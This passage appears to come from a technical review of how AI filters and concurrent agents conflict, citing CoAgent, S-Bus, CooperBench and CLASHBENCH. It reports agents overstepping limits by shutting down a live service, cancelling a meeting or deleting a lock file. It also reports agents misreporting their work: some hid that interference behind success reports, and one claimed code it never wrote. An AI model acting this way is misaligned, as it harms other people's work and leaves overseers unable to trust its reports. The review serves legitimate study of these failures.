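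Another redaction tool, Philter, resolves partial overlaps differently. Philterd's *Disambiguation* says that it typically keeps the span with the higher confidence and, if they are equal, generally the first one found. Applied strictly to the park, this rule could give "`<PERSON>` Square Park" and leave part of the location visible. The actual result may differ, because Philterd also says the system is meant to keep sensitive information covered. A team that replaces one tool with the other should retest overlaps, even if both tools use the same detectors.

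### Repairs that never settle

Some combinations of filters never reach a text that none of them would change. Suppose one filter appends a 12-word notice if the complete notice is missing, and another cuts any text to its first 20 words. The model writes a 15-word reply.

| Step | Words of reply | Words of notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Notice filter | 15 | 12 | 27 |
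| Length filter | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Notice filter | 15 | 5 + 12 | 32 |
| Length filter | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The last two steps then repeat forever. Each filter is stable by itself, but the result of running both depends on their order. If the system runs each filter once, the user gets a broken notice when the notice filter runs first, and a complete notice in a 27-word text when it runs second.

This is only a disagreement, since eight words of reply followed by the notice would satisfy both filters. The repairs never produce that text because the length filter always cuts from the end, where the notice is.

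If the filters always give the same result for the same text, the system can detect such a loop by storing the text after each round. Once a text recurs, further rounds will only repeat earlier texts. A filter that uses a language model may word its repair differently each time, so the texts may never match exactly even though the filters keep undoing each other's edits. The system therefore also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

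*Separate regions* prevent this loop. The system reserves 12 words for the notice and eight for the reply, and lets each filter change only its own part, so the order of the edits doesn't matter. But cutting the reply to eight words can change its meaning. Suppose the 15-word reply is "You can take both tablets together every day, but only if your own doctor agrees." Both filters would accept the first eight words, "You can take both tablets together every day", even though they leave out the condition that makes the advice safe.

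The model could instead write a new reply within the limit, such as "Ask your doctor before taking both tablets together." Ordinary code can then add the notice, so the model can't shorten or reword it.

### Edits that only hide

Another way to prevent loops is to restrict the kinds of edit that filters may make. *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) does this for augmented reality, which places virtual objects in a person's view of the real world through a headset or a car windscreen. Its prototype, Arya, enforces policies on what applications may display, such as one that stops virtual objects from covering pedestrians.

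Lebeck and colleagues noticed that policies could conflict if they were free to change objects in any way. One policy might move an object away from a pedestrian and onto a road sign, which would trigger another policy. Two policies might also repeatedly undo each other's changes to an object's transparency. The researchers considered resolving such conflicts as they arose, but instead limited policies to actions that couldn't conflict. A policy can make an object smaller, slower or more transparent, remove it, or prevent an application from creating it. All of these actions bring the user's view closer to the real world.

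Each policy sets a limit instead of an exact value. If one allows at most 50% opacity and another at most 30%, Arya applies the lower limit, so

displayed opacity = min(requested opacity, 50%, 30%).

The edits commute and are stable because taking a minimum gives the same result in any order, and repeating it changes nothing. Adding a third policy with a limit of 60% would leave the limit at 30%. If an application tries to make the object fully opaque later in the same video frame, Arya still applies the 30% limit, so the application can't undo the policy even briefly.

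The drawback is that Arya can't move an object to a better place. Lebeck and colleagues give the example of a safety message on a windscreen that should stay visible without covering a pedestrian. Their prototype's rule makes any object that covers a pedestrian completely transparent. If the designer applied this rule to every application, a collision warning drawn over a pedestrian would disappear. A faulty policy can therefore hide something the driver needs, although it can't make the display more intrusive.

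Arya was tested in simulated scenes of a home, a road and an office. Nine of the ten policies worked as intended, and the prototype could not test the tenth. With seven policies and 48 objects, enforcement barely affected the frame rate. When 500 objects all broke the policy that was slowest to enforce, the rate fell from 51.4 to 32.3 frames per second. Arya got the exact location of every person and sign from the simulator, while a real system would have to rely on imperfect sensors. In *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, a 2021 review of their work, Roesner and Kohno still listed sensor errors and more flexible policies among the remaining challenges.

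The same idea works for text if each filter marks characters to hide in the original draft, and the arbiter hides every character that any filter marked. The marks can be combined in any order with the same result. In the park example, a single block would cover the whole phrase, without falsely suggesting a person and a place. Each filter has to read the original draft, because if one hides a street name before an address filter runs, the address filter may no longer recognise the house number beside it.

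Hiding text can't correct a wrong figure or add a missing notice. It can also make a useful sentence useless, as when a privacy filter hides the name of a medicine in a warning about a dangerous combination. A filter that checks for required warnings therefore has to run after the filters that hide text.

### Choosing a remedy

The four remedies suit different kinds of conflict, and a system can combine them:

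| Remedy | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | Fixed notices, citations and other parts with a clear place | Rules about the whole text, such as tone, have no region of their own |
| Edits that only hide | Personal data and forbidden words | They can't add or correct anything |
| Recheck the merged text, with a limit on rounds | Small edits that rarely interfere | The filters may never agree |
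| Generate a new text under all the requirements | Conflicts that affect the meaning | It takes another model call and can introduce new mistakes |

Restricting edits to separate regions or to hiding text is the most predictable approach, because a developer can often show in advance that the order of the edits won't change the result. But it works only for requirements that can be met within those restrictions.

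Rechecking is useful with any merge. After combining the edits, the system runs every filter on the result and records whether any of them would make another change. This would have caught the broken notice above, but not Joe's name after the lowercase filter had run. The system has to recheck text before sending it, since it can't reliably take back a sentence the user has already read. In a streamed reply, this means holding back enough text for the filter that needs the most context.

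The merge should also report any conflict it couldn't resolve. IETF's *JSON Three-Way Merge* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, proposes this for JSON, a data format that programs often use for tool calls. The proposed merge returns a combined value, an ordered list of conflicts, or a report that it failed. According to the draft, simpler methods, such as keeping whichever version arrived last, can silently discard one party's change. For the delivery date, a reported conflict would let the system look up the correct figure instead of promising 20 days.

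When the model has to write new text, it should receive all the requirements together. If the system asks it to add the notice and then, in a separate request, to shorten the reply, the model may repeat the same loop as the two filters. Guardrails AI merges the requests from several validators into one when they concern the same text. It then repeats the process until the output passes or it reaches a maximum number of requests.

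Suppose a new draft satisfies every filter 70% of the time. If attempts were independent, three in a row would fail only 2.7% of the time, but a model that gets a requirement wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The system therefore needs a pre-approved fallback message, which it should send unedited because the filters could otherwise start changing it too.

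## Coordinating agents that change the same files and systems

Unlike the merges in the previous section, changes to a live system don't start from a fixed original, because each agent keeps changing what the others see. Lyu and colleagues recorded, second by second, how this caused the server-cluster failure mentioned in the first section.

The cluster used Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of servers. Each program is packaged as an *image*, and a *deployment* specifies which image to run and how many copies. A faulty update had left three deployments, including one called geo, with a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, a second deployment that used the same image and would later receive a small share of live traffic as a test.

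| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the image it read |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments it found |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. A's final check listed the canary, but A decided it wasn't part of the incident. The canary had no running copies yet, so it would cause no visible trouble until the next release sent it live traffic.

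Each agent relied on a stale read. B based its canary on an image that A then replaced, and A based its repair on a list that B had already made incomplete. Running the agents one after the other would have worked in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the good image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four bad deployments instead of three.

A run is *serializable* if the agents could have run one at a time, in some order, with each agent seeing the same things and the system ending in the same state. The recorded run isn't serializable, because either order would have left the canary with the good image.

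Giving the agents separate things to change would not have helped, because they never changed the same deployment. A changed only existing deployments, and B only created a new one. Lyu and colleagues also argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, since each step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong, because A saw the canary in its final check and could have looked at the canary's image.

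### What each kind of coordination costs

Databases have had this problem for decades, but a database transaction usually takes milliseconds, while an agent's task can take minutes or hours. The usual solutions therefore cause much longer delays with agents.

| Method | How it works | Main cost for agents |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Each agent starts when the previous one finishes | No time saved |
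| Divided write access | Each agent may change only its own files or settings | Stale reads remain, and somebody must know in advance what each agent will change |
| Separate copies | Each agent works on a copy, and somebody merges the copies later | The merge can miss contradictions, and many live systems can't be copied |
| Locks | An agent reserves whatever it reads or changes until it finishes | Other agents wait for minutes |
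| Optimistic execution with retry | Agents work freely, and an agent starts again if something it read has changed | Minutes of paid work are lost |

Under *two-phase locking*, the standard form of the fourth method, several agents can hold a read lock on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents. If two agents have both read an item and both want to change it, they *deadlock*, because each waits for the other to release its read lock. The system can end a deadlock only by stopping one agent and undoing its work. Agents are especially prone to deadlocks because they read so much. A coding agent, for example, may search a whole repository before it changes one line.

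Retrying has a further problem on live systems, where a change may already have affected users by the time a check fails. A database can keep a transaction's changes private until it has checked them, but an agent repairing a cluster needs its change to take effect immediately so that it can see whether the repair worked before choosing the next step.

### Telling an agent what has changed

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, doesn't lock anything or restart whole tasks. It relies on the agent's language model to judge whether another agent's change matters. It works as follows:

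1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order, such as A then B. The final result has to match that order, although the agents run at the same time.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and what it changes. When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns the value that fits the agent's place in the order, so B sees A's changes but A doesn't see B's.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent notifies B of the new value.
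4. B's model decides whether the change affects its work, and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and then reapplies the later one. If the later change simply overwrote the old value, CoAgent only records the earlier one, since the overwrite would have replaced it anyway.

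Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two agents that keep reacting to each other may never finish. Suppose x and y both start at 16. A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. If they act at once, each writes 8. If each is then notified of the other's change and corrects its own, both write 4, then 2, and keep halving. If A comes before B in the order, only B is notified. It changes y to 4 while x stays at 8, which is the same result as running A and then B.

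The fifth step requires an *inverse action* for every change. Before a tool acts, it saves what it needs to restore the previous state, so a tool that deletes a database has to copy it first. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no inverse. CoAgent blocks these until every earlier agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each method:

| Method | Time | Canary's final image | Work repeated |
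|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.2 s | Good | None |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | None |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Good | All of B's first attempt |
| Retry | 63.7 s | Good | About 32 s of B's work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | One setting |

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and B lost its work and had to wait for A to finish. With CoAgent, B received a notification when A repaired geo, 15.7 seconds into the run. B then reread geo's image and corrected the canary 6.4 seconds after A's change.

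### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

The full experiment used ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from cluster maintenance. The first task in each pair came from existing benchmarks, and Lyu and colleagues wrote the second to conflict with it. They ran each method ten times on each pair.

Uncoordinated agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents that took turns, but only 13% of their runs ended correctly. Locks and retry were far more accurate but little or no faster than taking turns. With locks, pairs of agents ran 1.04 times as fast as taking turns and deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run. With retry, they restarted 0.95 times per run, ran 0.93 times as fast as taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many *tokens*, the units of text that providers charge for.

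CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 15% more tokens. Its share of correct runs was about 5% lower. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided it didn't matter. If every conflicting pair of tasks has a 5% risk of this, a team that runs 20 pairs has a 64% chance of at least one such mistake. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes.

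Since the researchers designed every pair to conflict, the results don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary work. Where conflicts are rare, retry would waste much less and might be good enough.

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable under three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, whatever its place in the order.
- Agents act only through registered tools whose declarations are complete, and they read each notification before their next action.
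- A notified agent correctly judges what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

The second assumption rules out an ordinary command line, since a single command can read or change almost anything. CoAgent therefore includes another agent that builds declared tools on request and may inspect the system but not change it. In a separate test of 71 cluster tasks, this agent built 25 tools. An agent that used them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a command line. This test wasn't about conflicts, and the researchers attribute the gain mainly to the tools, which steered the agent towards likely faults.

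The first assumption excludes irreconcilable conflicts. If the image-deleting and image-restoring Wikipedia bots from the first section ran one at a time, their execution would be serializable by definition, but the last bot to run would determine whether the image stayed. Somebody would still have to decide which bot is right, because serializability only prevents errors caused by overlapping runs.

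### Working out what an agent has read

CoAgent needs every tool to declare what it reads. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents a system that infers what agents read from their web requests. The system manages shared documents and logs which version of each one an agent fetches. When an agent submits a change, S-Bus rejects it if any document in that agent's log has a newer version. The agent then has to read the new version and try again.

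In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read version 3 of a database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes it to SQLite in version 4. Without S-Bus, the first two would submit a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database, without any error appearing. S-Bus makes both submissions fail, and the agents redo them for SQLite.

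In a test with planning tasks, 590 of 639 submissions relied on an outdated version when the check was off, and none of 638 did when it was on. The check covers only what S-Bus can observe, and in Khan's main workload, the requests made during a single step showed only 26.1% of what the agent relied on. Keeping the log for a whole session covers much more, but Khan estimates that the true coverage is below 70%, because the agents' own reports of what they had used were often wrong.

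S-Bus's check could also have missed the canary. When B created the canary, geo hadn't changed since B read it. When A made its repairs, the three deployments hadn't changed since A read them. Both agents' changes would have passed unless the system also treated the *list* of deployments as an item with its own version. The builder of such a check therefore has to decide what counts as an item, and whether that includes lists and search results.

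Preventing stale reads doesn't always improve the result. In 600 runs in which each agent wrote its own document, the final documents were coherent whether or not the agents had read outdated versions. In 180 runs in which all the agents wrote to one document, every result contradicted itself with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% without its check. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes its own document. For a shared document, the agents need another way to reach a consistent text, such as the separate regions or complete rewrites described in the previous section.

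### Coding agents in one repository

Code is easy to copy, so coding agents often work on separate copies and merge their changes later. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, divide the resulting conflicts into three layers:

- In a *textual* conflict, both agents change the same lines, or one changes a file that the other deletes. The merging program can detect this.
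- In a *build* conflict, the merge succeeds but the program doesn't compile. For example, one agent adds a required input to a function and the other calls the function without it.
- In a *semantic* conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing.

Xu and colleagues measured the first layer on GitHub, a code-sharing website where a proposed change is called a pull request. They found pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time, one pair per repository, and tried to merge each pair. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products.

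Mixing products may not cause the higher rate, because repositories that attract several products may differ in other ways. Pairs that mix products are also rare, at 0.5% of all simultaneous pairs. In about 42% of the reported conflicts, one agent had changed a file that the other deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents. The rest involved only competing edits to the same lines.

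*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the main version of the code and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. It excluded pull requests that were already merged, so the rate for all agent work is probably lower. Small changes conflicted much less often, with a rate of about 10% in a group with a median of two changed lines, compared with nearly 30% in a group with a median of 25. Splitting work into small changes and merging them promptly should therefore help, although small changes may also differ from large ones in other ways. Both GitHub studies rely largely on agents from 2025.

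A clean merge can still produce broken code, so benchmarks also run tests on the merged version. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in real code libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other. The researchers had checked that the features were compatible. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

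Messages reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but didn't significantly improve success. In one failed run, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. When Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, they found three main causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it | 42% |
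| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents didn't answer questions or share what they knew | 26% |

One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the code wasn't there. Its partner worked in a separate copy and couldn't verify the claim. Agents could avoid this by sending the changed code with the claim.

On 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each extra agent brought another feature that had to pass. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, two would succeed together 69% of the time and four would do so 47% of the time, which is still well above the measured 30%.

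In a May report on the same benchmark, CooperBench (2026) found that when agents could see each other's changes, they sometimes copied them until both had the same code and one of the two features was missing. Putting a lead agent in charge of merging resolved most conflicts but made that agent a single point of failure, and 87% of the remaining failures came from a partial or broken merge.

More recent results are better. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that run into repeated problems propose working rules, such as requiring a review of any change to a shared interface. Once the team approves a rule, software applies it to later work. Pairs of agents using Relic succeeded on 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks, or 79.1%. Du and colleagues excluded the other 183 tasks as broken, which suggests that the January figures were too low. If every broken task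 counted as a failure in January, the 25% success rate would be about 35% on the valid tasks.

Newer models probably explain some of the remaining improvement. Du and colleagues compared pairs and single agents that used the same model on 47 tasks. Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. The difference is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but Relic avoided the large loss seen in January. The paired Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the first section, which didn't know about each other's tasks, did far worse than one agent given both tasks. When two changes are closely connected, giving both to one agent is still a sensible default.

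If the work has to be divided, the system can require agents to claim what they will change. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforceable claims that can be revised as the work develops, and checks whether agents' claims are compatible. When the paper appeared, a larger test on 30 CooperBench pairs was planned but had not been run. Claims that cover only changes wouldn't have prevented the canary failure, so agents would also need to claim important things they read.

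### Negotiation over a power grid

In the canary case, A and B both wanted the good image on the canary, and B only needed to know that A had changed geo. Agents that want different things can negotiate once somebody has noticed the conflict.

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tested two agents with directly conflicting plans on a simulated power grid with diesel generators and batteries. One agent tried to reduce costs. In the hour studied, it planned to draw 0.6 megawatts from the generators and 0.34 from the batteries. The other tried to keep reserves for emergencies, so it planned to keep the generators off and charge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts.

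The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, used three methods. They negotiated directly, negotiated through a third agent that acted as mediator, or sent proposals to an ordinary program that calculated a weighted average. The program gave each agent the weight

w = (distance of its first proposal from the last average) / (distance of its latest proposal from the last average).

An agent therefore had a weight of 2 if its latest proposal was half as far from the last average as its first proposal was. This weighting rewards agents for compromising. The table shows the average result of 20 trials for each goal, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

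| Method | Cost | Reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Weighted average | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods did at least slightly better than the midpoint on both goals. The agents could give up diesel, which mattered less to the cost agent, in exchange for some use of the batteries. Direct negotiation usually reached a result where any improvement on one goal would have harmed the other, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The averages alone don't show greater fairness, since the mediator had the largest gap between the two goals.

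Negotiation can also fail. In one trial, direct negotiation reached agreement in five rounds and the mediator in nine, but the weighted average did not reach agreement within the ten-round limit. The agent protecting reserves had almost stopped compromising because it would not let the batteries discharge. The program then imposed its latest average. A designer should check such a default against each agent's contract, since it takes effect when the agents fail to agree.

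The study covers one simulated hour and two agents instructed to seek agreement. The agents exchanged five rounds of proposals even in the fastest of these examples, so negotiation suits slow decisions with trade-offs. A notification is a simpler way to handle a stale read.

### When another task already holds the resource

Locks, claims and agreements work only if agents respect them. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, tested what agents do when they need a resource that another task is already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. In each of 268 cases, they gave an agent a task that they had checked would work when the resource was free and fail or slow down when it wasn't.

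The agent had permission to stop the first task, but nobody had told it who owned that task or whether it could interfere. Xie and colleagues argue that the agent should first look for a way to do its own work without affecting the other task. If it finds none, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide.

The tests covered 17 models in three agent programs, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the first task failed. One agent shut down a live service to free a graphics processor for a training job. Another cancelled a team's regular meeting to book the room for a client. Both reported success without mentioning the shutdown or the cancellation.

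Agents usually knew about the conflict when they interfered. They explicitly recognised it in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. Even in runs where the agent reported the conflict to the user, it interfered before the user could decide 65.6% of the time and left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time.

Xie and colleagues found that in 31.9% of runs where an agent had deliberately and successfully displaced the other task, its final answer reported success but mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference. They call this "deceptive concealment". An omission doesn't establish that the agent meant to deceive anybody, though the effect on the person whose task failed is the same either way.

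The share of runs in which the agent finished its task at the other's expense ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max in the same program. The share also varied with the type of resource. It was 54.5% when the first task held a lock or reservation, but 13.9% when the two tasks could share the resource at a reduced speed.

In one run, an agent found a lock file showing that another process was changing a code repository. The agent deleted the file and carried on. A lock therefore protects a resource only if the agent has no permission to remove the lock.

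Xie and colleagues found that asking agents to avoid affecting existing work only slightly reduced the share that completed their task at the other's expense, from 44.5% to 38.2%. Telling agents they could stop local processes if necessary raised the share by about six percentage points.

The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its rates don't estimate how often agents interfere in practice. Every case contained a conflict, and the agents had broad permissions and could call tools without a user's approval. Most combinations of model and case had only one run. Another language model judged whether interference was deliberate, but it was right in 98% of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand.

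Du and colleagues' experiments with Relic also suggest that enforcing a rule works better than only stating it. They gave a software project to new agents that had not helped write the team's rules. Without the rules, the agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks. This rose to 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and to 41.2% when software also enforced them. The experiment measured program quality, not interference with other tasks, but it tested the same rules with and without enforcement.

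Xie and colleagues recommend limited permissions, quotas, isolation between tasks and saved copies for recovery. If each agent runs under its own account, the operating system can block it from stopping another agent's process or deleting that agent's lock. A calendar can likewise let only the organiser cancel a meeting, so another agent that needs the room has to find a different one or ask the organiser.
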